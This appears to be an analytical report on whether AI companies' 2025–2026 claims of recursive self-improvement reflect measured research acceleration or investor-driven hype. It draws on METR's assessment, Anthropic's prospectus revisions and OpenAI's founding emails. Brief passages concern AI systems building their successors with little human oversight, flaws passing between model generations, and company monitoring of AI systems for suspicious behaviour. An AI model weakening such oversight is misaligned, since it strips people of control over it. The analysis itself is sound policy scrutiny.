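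Still, twelvefold productivity and a doubled pace are compatible. In the rough model above, staff who were 12 times as productive would make the overall pace 2.2 times as fast, close to METR's estimate. METR likewise says the interviews and surveys are consistent with AI having doubled the pace. They would also be consistent with staff who were five times as productive but overestimated their productivity in the poll, in which case the same model would give a pace 1.6 times as fast.

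Outsiders had been arguing about such figures since the spring. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks exactly what question Anthropic put to the staff who reported a fourfold gain, and how long they spent answering it. It makes the modest request that Anthropic either say plainly that it doesn't think much of the survey or have named leaders, such as Jared Kaplan, give their own estimates of a precisely defined quantity.

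Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to estimate the gain in researchers' productivity without asking people about it. He started from Anthropic's figure that each engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as before. Coding is only part of the job, and people write more code for less important purposes when code is easier to produce, so eight times the code means much less than eight times the research. But under standard economic assumptions, every model Kwa tried implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. His most questionable assumption is that a line of code was as good and as concise as it had been before 2025, since language models can write wordy code. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with him, and that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did. Even if he is right, doubling researchers' output would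 speed up progress by much less than a factor of two.

Anthropic used surveys of its staff to reassure people in February and to impress them in June, but the surveys were too weak as evidence for either purpose. The November assessment matters mainly because it doesn't depend on how productive anyone felt.

### The August risk report

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic published its next risk report, covering February to July. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research "low" in the 186-page report, but with noticeably less conviction. One reason was that its best task-based tests had saturated, meaning its models now did so well that the tests could no longer distinguish a capable model from a more capable one.

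Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, but did not yet believe it was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi complained that Anthropic several times conceded versions of his objections but left its conclusions unchanged.

METR had seen a private version of the same report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside its main assessment, notes that the public version gave the acceleration as "less than" twofold, while the private one implied a figure of 1.97. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

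The public statement was literally true, since 1.97 is less than 2, but a reader could not have told from it whether Anthropic's research was running 20% faster or 97% faster. METR's own later estimate had an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 has no statistical meaning. A company that was serious about an early warning should probably have treated the two figures as the same.

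This episode counts against the simplest version of the hype explanation, since a company trying to exaggerate would have published the larger number, especially in a summer when it was preparing to sell shares. The outside measurement was also close to the private figure. Under the sincere-belief explanation, a company's errors should go in both directions, and this one was too low.

The threshold gave Anthropic a reason to stay below 2, so modesty isn't the only possible explanation. Fear of helping rivals explains this less well than it explains METR's redactions, because competitors would not have gained much from learning that the speed-up was nearly twofold, though they might have gained from learning how Anthropic achieved it. Anthropic may also have been cautious, since its researchers knew how uncertain their estimate was and may have preferred a public statement they were sure they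 could defend.

Anthropic's response to METR's finding could reveal more about the motive. In his post of 5 November, McCandlish, who is also the company's responsible scaling officer, promised a report within weeks with Anthropic's own analysis of its speed and where it stood against its policy. If the company wanted to avoid the threshold, it could dispute METR's 80% or find a reading of "substantially" that the number doesn't satisfy. If the August wording was just caution, the company should find it fairly easy to accept that it had crossed the threshold, since an outside evaluator had already found that plausible.

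### Counting the work that AI leads

Anthropic also publishes an R&D Automation Index, which tracks how much of its AI research and development Claude does and how independently. In September it reported that Claude "leads" 26% of this work, up from under 1% in February. Claude does so under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

Anthropic's critics have found the 26% figure surprisingly useful for an advertisement. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces Nathan Calvin's list of complaints about the company, which includes the figure alongside the weakening of Anthropic's commitment to pause. The figure can sound like an achievement to investors and an admission of fault to people who want the work to slow down.

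The index does not measure speed. If the 26% of work that Claude leads used to take 26% of the staff's time, and Claude now does it instantly, the rest would still take 74% of the original time. By Amdahl's law, research would then go about 1.35 times faster. The true effect could be smaller if people spend time supervising Claude, or if Claude leads projects that nobody would otherwise have bothered to do. It could also be larger, because Claude helps with the remaining 74%.

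The index rose strikingly fast. Benjamin Todd, quoted by Zvi, extrapolated Anthropic's data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year. This projection assumes that the remaining work resembles the work Claude has already taken over. But companies usually automate the easiest tasks first, so the index could reach 90% and stay there, with people still making the most important decisions.

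OpenAI's September 2026 claim that it had built its "automated research intern" also rests on the company's own measurements. Those measurements show that people still had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully. This is consistent with the claim, because the intern is meant to work under human direction, but it shows that agents can meet OpenAI's target and still be far from doing research without people. OpenAI says only that it is "making strong progress" toward its March 2028 target.

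METR's assessment covers only Anthropic and can't confirm any of this. OpenAI's figures still appear only in its own documents, so few outsiders have good reason to trust them. The same would have been true of Anthropic's 1.97 if only Anthropic had published it.

### Measurements that point the other way

In the summer, before METR's assessment, human reviewers rejected both papers in the academics' test of open-ended research. The two results differ mainly because the academics tested whether AI could do research alone, while METR asked how much faster people were working with it. The academics' agents also ran on a weaker model than those METR could see. Both results fit what Anthropic's staff told METR, that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting them rather than through fully autonomous work.

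In November, Ramez Naam published evidence that OpenAI's systems were improving more slowly on real tasks than forecasts implied. His data run to October, so this evidence is harder to dismiss as out of date. But it comes mostly from OpenAI, and METR's from Anthropic, so both could be right. One company's research may have sped up more than the other's. Or benchmark scores may rise faster than success on real work, which would also make METR's index less reliable. Assessing OpenAI on the same terms would help to decide between these possibilities.

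People who distrust benchmarks sometimes look at revenue instead, since customers are unlikely to pay for a model just because it scores well on tests. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and an annualised 8 times in 2026 up to the time of writing. He points out that OpenAI had been growing at three to four times a year and Anthropic at ten, so the total would grow faster as Anthropic became a larger part of it, even if neither company's own growth rate rose.

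Combined revenue can grow faster each year even if each company's growth rate stays the same. Suppose one company earns $90 million and multiplies its revenue by 3.5 each year, while another earns $10 million and multiplies its revenue by 10. Their combined revenue grows by a factor of about 4.2 in the first year, 5.1 in the second and 6.6 in the third. Claims that the industry as a whole is accelerating often have this problem, but METR's main estimate avoids it because it follows a single company.

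### One doubling or several

RSI requires more than a faster pace, because each improved model also has to speed up work on the next one. After one year, a company that has doubled its pace once can't be distinguished by its progress from one whose pace will double every year, because both have made two years' worth of progress at the old pace. After three years, the first has made six years' worth and the second 14.

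METR's estimate can't yet distinguish between them. METR reports that it saw no evidence of a serious bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power in the next 12 months, and that this leaves a significant risk of further acceleration. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail, and it isn't confident in its final view. Anthropic redacted the analysis, so outsiders can't judge whether METR should be confident in that view.

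Zvi writes that a naive extrapolation puts full RSI less than a year away. For that to happen, the pace would have to keep rising and AI would have to take over the choices that Anthropic's researchers still make. METR was told of "some signs" that autonomous work would soon play a larger role. If METR repeats the assessment in a year, the share of progress that came from autonomous work will be more informative than whether the headline figure has risen from 1.9 to 3, because a company can speed up a great deal while people still decide the direction of its research.

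## What the companies told investors and what they wrote in private

Five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic said in its prospectus that it had met its acceleration threshold. Investors can sue over a false claim in a prospectus much more easily than over one in an essay. If the companies' talk of recursive self-improvement (RSI) were mostly hype, we would expect to find less of it in documents like the prospectus, and in old emails between colleagues who had no shares to sell.

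### What a false statement can cost

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public first files a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), usually on Form S-1. Most of it is the prospectus that investors read. SEC staff review the draft and ask questions, but they don't vouch for it, and the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice saying so. The main penalty for a false statement comes later, if buyers who lost money sue.

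Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, those buyers can sue if the registration statement contained a false or misleading claim about something a reasonable investor would care about. They don't have to show that the company intended to deceive anyone, and the company has very few defences. Damages cover, at most, the difference between the issue price and what the shares are worth later. Anthropic offered 980 million shares at $83 each, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. If the price fell to $73 because a misstatement came to light, buyers could claim up to $9.8 billion. But the shares opened at $111.50, so they would have to fall by about a quarter, to below $83, before anyone had a claim of this kind.

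Claims made elsewhere carry less risk for the company.

| Where the company makes the claim | Example | What an investor who sues must show |
|---|---|---|
| Registration statement | Anthropic's S-1 | The claim was materially false or misleading |
| Roadshow | Anthropic's video of November 2026 | The same, but the company escapes if it took reasonable care |
| Private pitch or public essay | Anthropic's 2023 pitch deck and June 2026 essay | The company knew the claim was false, or was reckless, and the investor relied on it |

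In 1995 Congress created a safe harbour that protects companies from investor lawsuits over forecasts that turn out wrong, provided they gave meaningful warnings, but it excluded initial public offerings. Judges have extended some protection to those offerings through a doctrine called "bespeaks caution", under which a forecast isn't misleading if specific warnings accompany it. A company in Anthropic's position therefore has strong reason to attach a detailed warning to each ambitious forecast.

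The law is also lenient towards honest opinions. In a 2015 case about the pharmacy company Omnicare, the Supreme Court held that an opinion in a registration statement isn't untrue merely because it proves wrong. The company is liable if it didn't hold the opinion, or if it left out facts that would have changed how investors understood the opinion's basis. Most claims about RSI are opinions about the future, so a prospectus is better evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believed than of whether they were right.

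Vague boasts carry even less legal risk. Courts call them puffery and dismiss lawsuits over them, on the grounds that no reasonable investor would rely on them. OpenAI's "early signs" of RSI and Zuckerberg's "glimpses" of self-improvement would probably qualify, though it's awkward for a company to argue that its own statements shouldn't have been taken seriously.

The SEC's first cases over false AI claims concerned what a company had already built or done. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a combined $400,000 without admitting or denying the charges. The SEC said Delphia had told clients it used their data in its investment algorithms when it didn't. In June the agency charged the founder of Joonko, a recruitment start-up, with defrauding investors of at least $21 million, partly through false claims about its AI. A claim that RSI is close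 is a prediction, and the SEC would have a much harder time proving it false.

### Why 93 pages of warnings prove little

Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* counts 88 risk factors over 93 pages in the S-1 that Anthropic filed on 26 October. Several concern self-improvement. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* cites a warning that models could pass their flaws on to the models they help to build, which would be "difficult to detect or remediate". Anthropic also warned that its use of AI in research might make its models more capable faster than it could make them safe. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* quotes that warning, so it was already in the October version.

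These passages are weak evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe, because a company may be sued for omitting a risk that materialises but loses almost nothing by listing one that doesn't. Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies share offerings, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks. Even if Anthropic's leaders privately thought RSI was a fantasy, its lawyers would probably have included the same warning, if only because the company had published an essay about RSI in June.

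Anthropic gave risks an unusual amount of space. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that they took up about 80 of the 261 pages (31%) in the main body of an earlier draft. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, gave them about 38 of 277 pages (14%) when it listed in June. But SpaceX also has a rocket business, and a long risk section could reflect either a company's worry or its lawyers' caution.

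A change in wording from "may" to "has" is more informative, because the company is usually admitting that a hypothetical risk has occurred. American courts have let investors sue companies that described something as a possibility when it had already happened, so lawyers watch for such wording.

If anything, Anthropic toned down its warnings for investors. According to thezvi's close reading, the S-1 mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats AI alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. He thinks Anthropic wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible. In September, Amodei had written on his website that "we must slow the pace" at which AI models improve. The prospectus also describes caution as a commercial handicap. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* quotes a warning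 that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". The September draft didn't include a figure for safety spending, although Anthropic had said publicly that month that safety work took about 6% of its AI research computing in a sample week in July.

### A business plan that depends on the loop

The promises were bolder. Anthropic's S-1 led thezvi to conclude that the company's core business plan is "closing the loop", which he equates with RSI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. Anthropic could have left this plan out and described itself as a seller of coding tools with fast-growing revenue without being sued.

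Anthropic's speed of research matters so much to shareholders partly because its revenue depends on new models. Hürriyet Daily News reports that more than 80% of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, so the company has to replace its main product about twice a year. It sells more if AI shortens the work on each new model, but customers can leave just as quickly when a rival's AI does this first.

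It isn't clear how much of the loop Anthropic meant to close. The phrase could mean RSI in the strict sense, or AI doing nearly all the research while people supervise it. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report on the amended filing, supports the second meaning. According to that account, Anthropic didn't expect at the time that it could safely use Claude to design new frontier models fully autonomously, without meaningful human oversight or understanding of the process, and it was considering changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy to keep people in control.

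If "closing the loop" is meant in the strict sense, Anthropic told investors that its business depends on something it doesn't yet know how to do safely. If it means supervised automation, the plan is coherent, but thezvi's label overstates it. Anthropic's lawyers seem more likely to have approved the second meaning, since both statements can then be true.

The draft prospectus also described what Anthropic calls "Powerful AI". The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models* quotes the description as AI that "can exceed top human experts across nearly all cognitive domains". Anthropic expects such systems to run for weeks with little human help and to control laboratory equipment and robots. This is a forecast about AGI, an older and broader ambition than recursive self-improvement. An AI with these abilities could presumably do AI research too, but a company could sell it to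 hospitals and banks for decades without letting it build its successor.

Anthropic also reported in the filing, according to Mint, that Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to its code in September and that its average engineer contributed 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. The figures it gave in June were 80% and eight times. Anthropic presumably checked the new figures carefully, since they are statements of fact in a registration statement. But the jump from eight to 45 within a few months is so large that the two figures may not measure the same thing. The June figure was for the typical engineer, and a few people running hundreds of agents can raise an average far above what is typical. Either way, METR's much smaller estimate of the speed-up is a better guide to progress.

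In 2023, Anthropic told a few investment firms that the companies with the best models might soon be too far ahead to catch. In its 2026 prospectus, it was much less confident about keeping its lead and warned that "the degree of differentiation among advanced AI models may narrow". The earlier claim may have been sales talk, but the change could also reflect lawyers' caution or three years of watching competitors keep up.

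Dates seem to be more common in interviews. In December 2025 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told the Guardian that AI might begin to improve itself between 2027 and 2030, according to Storyboard18's *Anthropic co-founder warns AI could design its own successor by 2030*. He said existing safeguards might no longer be enough once an AI system was training its own successor. The prospectus contains a similar worry, but Anthropic didn't tell investors when to expect the further acceleration it forecast.

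### The paragraph about the threshold

Anthropic revised one paragraph of its prospectus twice in the two weeks after filing it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the versions, along with the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the document in which Anthropic describes the model's tests and risks.

| Date in 2026 | Document | What Anthropic wrote |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | Original S-1 | It "may not identify" a significant acceleration until after it has occurred |
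| 2 November | First amendment | It had "in the past not identified" one until afterwards, and it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | Mythos 5.2 system card | It doesn't consider this model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Second amendment | It has "made a determination that we have met this threshold", based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

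Zinner's newsletter credits a bot as his co-author, so the exact wording needs some care, though he links to each filing. UA.News independently describes the 2 November version, including a sentence in which Anthropic said it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Anthropic dropped that sentence eight days later.

The first revision replaced a possibility with an admission that Anthropic had already failed at least once to notice that its own research was speeding up. This is probably the most candid change in the filing, because it makes the company look less in control of its technology. The change may not have been entirely voluntary, since an investor could have sued over the October wording if Anthropic knew of such a failure, and SEC staff may have asked about it. The admission supports METR's worry that a company could cross the threshold without knowing.

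The second revision depends on Anthropic's threshold, which can be met in two ways. One is to have a model that could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, and Anthropic wrote in the card that Mythos 5.2 doesn't seem close to that. The other is for the company to "observe or expect" the AI-driven doubling of pace that METR had tried to measure, and on 10 November Anthropic relied on the word "expect".

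Zinner points out that the card and the filing can both be correct, because the card is about one model and the filing is about the direction of the company's research. He also gives a good reason to let expectations count, which is that benchmark scores arrive only after the research that produced them, so a company that waits for the scores will take precautions late. But outsiders can't check an expectation. Anthropic didn't say which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expected from them, and its forecasts for future models were among the material it had removed from METR's report.

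Basing the determination on future models was also convenient for Anthropic, because it could accept METR's general conclusion without correcting its own earlier one. If Anthropic had said that its existing models had already doubled the pace, it would have raised the question of whether its August risk report was wrong. METR had already raised that possibility, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic hadn't crossed the threshold by 15 July.

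Under the policy, the doubling counts only if the trend also seems likely to bring greater acceleration. So if Anthropic applied its rule as written, it was telling investors that it expected research to keep speeding up, which is closer to a claim about RSI than any count of code. Under the Omnicare ruling, a company is liable for stating an opinion it doesn't hold, so Anthropic's leaders would have taken a pointless legal risk if they privately disagreed.

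That risk was smaller than it sounds, because Anthropic put the statement among its warnings. Investors who lose money can more easily complain that a company hid a danger than that it exaggerated one. METR's assessment, published on 5 November, had also made it riskier to leave the wording unchanged, since anyone who bought shares could have asked why the prospectus still used the word "may". A company with no strong views about RSI might well have made the same change on legal advice. The determination is therefore moderate evidence that Anthropic's leaders believed it. The business plan is somewhat better evidence, because Anthropic was not obliged to stake its commercial future on the idea.

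### After the determination

Anthropic doesn't seem to have advertised the change. On 12 November Zinner found no announcement of it in the company's newsroom or on its policy page, where the latest dated entry was the August risk report. That is odd for a company using RSI to excite the market, especially in the week of its roadshow. But Anthropic was already telling investors in the roadshow video how much they stood to gain as RSI approached, and a press release about a safety threshold would mainly have added alarming information.

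Meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to more monitoring but does not commit it to a pause. Its policy describes an "eyes on everything" state, in which the company would record all critical AI development and use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems. Anthropic also plans more security research and systematic tests of whether its models are aligned. The policy contains stronger recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". In the 10 November filing, the company said it was still evaluating what meeting the threshold implied and would report further.

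Amodei was less guarded on the day the shares began trading. He promised that "we will pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as safety required, and that Anthropic would not bend to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times. In the prospectus, thezvi had found no such promise to slow down alone. The difference could mean that Amodei's public commitments are firmer than what his company is willing to put in a legal document. He may also have felt freer to speak after the sale, when a statement could no longer become part of the offering.

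### The filing OpenAI didn't publish

The public can't yet make the same comparison for OpenAI. The company filed confidentially for a share sale in June 2026, but Altman later signalled that it would not go ahead amid growing safety risks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). SEC staff can read a confidential draft, but the public sees it only if the company proceeds. Outsiders therefore can't check whether OpenAI's March 2028 date for an automated researcher stayed in the filing after legal review.

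In its "Compute is the ballgame" memo to investors, OpenAI made a case that didn't rely on AI doing any research, which was more ordinary than the case it made to the public on its livestream. If OpenAI talked about recursive self-improvement mainly to impress investors, they should have heard the boldest version, so the memo counts against that explanation. But a single memo doesn't show what OpenAI told investors in meetings.

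Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, have been public for years, so the safe harbour covers forecasts in their regular filings. A prediction about RSI carries less legal risk for them than it did for Anthropic, so legal caution would be a weaker explanation if their filings didn't include one.

### Emails from OpenAI's first years

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI in 2015 and left its board in 2018, sued it in 2024. Both sides released emails to support their case, making public some of what the founders wrote to each other when OpenAI was a small nonprofit.

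On 2 January 2016, a few weeks after OpenAI's launch, its research director, Ilya Sutskever, wrote to Musk, Altman and Greg Brockman about an article on whether AI developers should publish their work. The article discussed a hard takeoff, in which an AI system rapidly becomes vastly more capable, typically by improving itself. Sutskever reasoned that if this happened, and if safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, then publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous with enough computing power build unsafe AI. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and Musk agreed.

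This is good evidence that OpenAI's founders took rapid self-improvement seriously enough that it affected their plans, at a time when they had no shares to sell. Altman had also raised the subject in public before OpenAI existed, in an early 2015 blog post suggesting that regulators could require a person to approve each round of changes by self-improving software. Neither man said that rapid self-improvement was close, and Sutskever's argument was conditional throughout.

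The same email also supports a more cynical explanation. Sutskever added that sharing everything was still the right strategy for the time being, because it helped with recruitment. So OpenAI's founders were willing to promote openness to attract researchers while privately expecting to abandon it. That is relevant to the company's later statements about RSI, although most of the people who wrote them were not on the email.

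Most of the other well-known emails are only about AGI. In May 2015 Altman told Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, so it would be better if someone other than Google did it first. In September 2017 Brockman and Sutskever worried that Musk's proposed structure could give him absolute control over AGI. These messages show that the founders expected the technology to be extremely powerful and were competing over it from the start, but they don't show that the founders expected AI to improve itself.

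RSI doesn't appear in these emails, but that isn't strong evidence that the founders ignored it. Lawyers chose which messages to release. The case was about money, control and whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission, so neither side had much reason to search for ten-year-old forecasts of automated research.

There is no similar collection for Anthropic. The closest thing to a private record of its views on self-improvement is the unredacted August risk report. In that report, the company gave figures that amounted to a larger claim than the one it made in public.

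## Whether the claims followed technical progress or financing

Private records can suggest what a company's leaders believed, but rarely why they spoke in a particular week. People who think that talk of recursive self-improvement (RSI) is mainly about money often cite the timing of announcements. OpenAI announced its dates for automated research on the day it completed its restructuring, and Anthropic published *When AI builds itself* three days after filing to sell shares. How strongly this timing supports their view depends on how often the companies raise money and on what their researchers had just achieved.

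### The first week of June 2026

Anthropic raised $65 billion on Thursday 28 May and announced its confidential filing on Monday 1 June, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO*. The essay appeared that Thursday. *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) reported that some observers wondered whether Anthropic was stirring up hype before its share sale. Noah Giansiracusa, a Bentley University mathematician, told Scientific American that he didn't think the essay was "a genuine call to slow down".

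The essay appeared a week after the May round, too late to affect it, and 167 days before Anthropic priced its public offering. It could still have shaped investors' views of the company, but that would have been early to start promoting the offering.

Securities law may explain why Anthropic published the essay early. A company preparing to list must avoid publicity that could stir up demand for its shares before investors can read a prospectus. An SEC rule protects statements made more than 30 days before the public filing, as long as they don't mention the offering. Anthropic published the essay in June, 144 days before its public filing on 26 October, when the legal risk was much lower than it would have been in the autumn. But a company would have had this reason to publish early whether or not it was sincere.

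The filing almost certainly didn't prompt the essay. Anthropic credits 25 people with writing it, making its charts, collecting its data or commenting on drafts, and says the staff it quotes were giving their views as of May. That work must have begun before the filing, which came only three days before the essay. A draft registration statement also takes months to prepare, and Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) cites reports that the company had brought in a law firm by early December. Anthropic must have been preparing both documents at once, and could have moved either date by a few weeks if it had wanted to keep them apart.

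Anthropic also had new results to report. Most of the essay's best figures date from March to May 2026, when staff were using Claude Mythos Preview. The essay would have been much less convincing if Anthropic had published it in November 2025. It would have reported a success rate of about 26% on the most open-ended coding tasks, rather than 76%. Anthropic's best model then had only matched researchers on the test based on their wrong turns, and the agents had not yet run their project on supervising stronger models.

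Outsiders were also noticing a change. Around the same time, Todd used public data, such as revenue and test results, to examine whether the previous three months were the start of an acceleration in AI.

Financing and technical progress are hard to separate because progress can lead to financing. A much better model brings in customers, which attracts investors. It also gives the company something to write about. Mythos Preview could therefore have led to both the funding round in May and the essay in June, even if Anthropic planned them independently.

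### OpenAI's livestream

OpenAI's claims in October 2025 fit the financing explanation better, because in the week of its restructuring the company had no technical result of comparable importance. GPT-5 had come out 82 days earlier, and one of OpenAI's experimental models had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July.

OpenAI deliberately made the two announcements on the same day, since it used the broadcast to explain both its new structure and its plans. According to The Decoder, Altman said the company's work rested on research, product and infrastructure. A company that has just made it easier to raise enormous sums has reason to explain how it would use them, and OpenAI could do so by giving a date for an automated researcher. Altman said the potential impacts were so large that being open about the goal was in the public interest. That is a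 reason to announce the dates, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI chose that day.

### How often chance would produce a coincidence

Suppose a company has 12 financing events in 18 months, counting funding rounds, filings and large share sales, and we draw a 15-day window around each, from a week before to a week after. If none of the windows overlap, they cover 180 of about 548 days, or 33%. A statement published on a random day would then have about a one in three chance of appearing to be timed to a financing event.

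Critics also choose which statements to mention. If a company makes seven major statements on random days, and each has a one-in-three chance of falling inside a fundraising window, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (2/3)⁷, or about 94%. The chance that at least two do is 74%. Someone looking for two suspicious examples would usually find them, even if the company ignored its fundraising calendar.

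Real financing events tend to cluster, so the windows around them overlap and cover fewer days. After the funding round and the filing in the spring, Anthropic filed its prospectus publicly on 26 October 2026. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) dates an amendment to 2 November, a price range to 10 November, the final price to 18 November and the first trading to 19 November. Windows around all seven events cover 44 of the 176 days from 28 May to 19 November, or 25%.

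These dates, however, leave out most of the work of raising money. When Anthropic reportedly hired its lawyers in late 2025, it also had a private funding round under way that valued it at $300 billion, according to Semafor. If preparing to sell shares counts as financing, Anthropic was financing itself more or less continuously from then until its shares began trading. Anything it published in that period would coincide with financing, so the overlap with the June filing would not help show whether financing prompted the claims.

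### Counting with the actual dates

The table covers seven major statements that OpenAI and Anthropic made in the 18 months before Anthropic's listing. It shows whether each statement fell within the 15-day window for a financing event or model release by the same company.

| Date | Statement | Financing event in the window | New general model in the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 June 2025 | Altman's *The Gentle Singularity* | No | Yes: o3-pro, the same day |
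| 28 October 2025 | OpenAI's livestream | Yes: restructuring, the same day | No |
| 4 June 2026 | Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* | Yes: draft filing, three days earlier | Yes: Claude Fable 5, five days later |
| 6 September 2026 | OpenAI's report on its research intern, and Pachocki's essay | No | Yes: GPT-6 Astra, three days earlier |
| 9 September 2026 | Lehane's call for national rules | No | Yes: GPT-6 Astra, six days earlier |
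| 12 September 2026 | Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* | No | No |
| 10 November 2026 | Anthropic's roadshow video | Yes: price range, the same day | Yes: Claude Mythos 5.2, one day earlier |

Three of the seven statements fall inside financing windows, and five fall inside windows around model releases. If financing windows cover a third of all days, three or more of seven random dates would fall inside them 43% of the time, so the count is not good evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic timed their statements to their fundraising.

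The five matches with model releases are only slightly more impressive, because the companies release models so often. The charts in Anthropic's essay include seven models that the company released between September 2025 and April 2026, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.7. The windows around those releases cover about 45% of the days in that period. If seven dates were chosen at random, five or more would fall within a window about 15% of the time.

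Small changes to the rules also change the result. The roadshow video was part of a share sale, so it was bound to fall inside a financing window. OpenAI's o3-pro was a version of an existing model that used more computing power on each answer, so it might not count as a new model. The statements of 6 and 9 September came from the same company in the same week. If we drop the video, ignore o3-pro and treat the two September statements as one, two of the remaining five statements match a financing event and two match a model release. If we instead widen the window to 15 days on each side, all seven match a release.

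The count leaves out OpenAI's blueprint of 3 June 2026, which reported "early signs" of RSI, because OpenAI filed its own confidential draft around then and the exact filing date determines whether the blueprint falls inside a financing window. Parekh (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1, more on “Mo’ Money & Mo’ Problems”*, recalls noting at the time of Anthropic's filing that OpenAI had also filed, so the blueprint probably does fall inside one. Including it would put four of eight claims inside financing windows, which would still happen by chance about a quarter of the time.

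Some dates also have simpler explanations. OpenAI had set its September 2026 deadline for the research intern more than ten months in advance, so it was likely to say something about automated research that month regardless of what it had just released or whether it was raising money.

Anthropic kept discussing RSI after its share sale. On 30 November, 11 days after its shares began trading, it published Amodei's proposal for legal limits to prevent full RSI. But its leaders still had reason to care about the share price. The Tech Portal reports that the co-founders can't sell their shares for up to a year after the listing, and that most other existing holders have to wait up to 180 days. If the leaders talk about RSI to support the price, their reason to do so lasts well into 2027.

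### Google and Meta

Comparing companies avoids some of these problems. If companies talk about self-improvement because they need outside capital, those that can pay for AI out of existing profits should talk about it less than OpenAI and Anthropic do.

Google fits this prediction quite well, at least until the autumn of 2026. Speaking to Axios in January 2026 about models that keep learning, Demis Hassabis compared the task with chess, which DeepMind's AlphaZero had learned by playing against itself, and said the real world was "way messier, way more complicated than the game".

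Google's leaders were bolder in private. In February 2025, co-founder Sergey Brin wrote a memo to the staff working on Gemini, the company's main AI model, and it soon leaked to the press. He told them that artificial general intelligence would arrive with a takeoff in which AI improves itself, probably with a lot of human help at first, and that this made their models' coding ability especially important. OpenAI and Anthropic later made similar claims in public, and Brin's memo came months before Altman described a "larval version" of RSI.

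Google also had a result it could have promoted more heavily. In May 2025 it announced AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose changes to programs and test them. AlphaEvolve had made one of the calculations used to train Gemini 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. Google had a founder who expected self-improvement and a small measured example of it, but its best-known AI executive still spoke cautiously. One would expect this if companies need a reason to advertise RSI besides believing in it.

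Meta fits the prediction much less well, because Zuckerberg made one of the boldest claims of 2025 without needing private investors to pay for his laboratory. His public letter that July described "glimpses" of self-improvement. A few weeks later, Fortune (2025) pointed out that Meta got nearly all its revenue from advertising, with $46.6 billion in the latest quarter. It said that start-ups such as Safe Superintelligence had made advanced AI their central mission, while Meta was still mainly improving the products that keep people on Facebook and Instagram.

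Zuckerberg needed researchers, so competition for talent can explain Meta's claims better than competition for capital. He also published his letter on the day Meta reported its quarterly results, when shareholders were paying attention. Meta was planning to spend a lot of their money on AI, and they might have preferred to receive it as dividends.

By the summer of 2026, it was less clear that Meta could comfortably pay for AI from its profits, because its cash flow had fallen by 91% (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta earnings reveal cash flow drops 91%*). If the need for financing drives claims about recursive self-improvement, the pressure to impress investors should have been growing.

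By 2 July, Zuckerberg sounded less confident, at least inside the company. Paul and Rozen's *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI agent tech progressing slower than expected* describes a recording of a staff meeting that day, in which he said that the development of AI agents over the previous four months "hasn't really accelerated in the way that we expected". When Meta's executives planned a large reorganisation at the start of the year, they had been "super optimistic" about tools like Anthropic's Claude Code. Meta then laid off about 10% of its staff and moved roughly 7,000 people into teams focused on AI. Zuckerberg still expected the investments to bring more significant benefits within three to six months.

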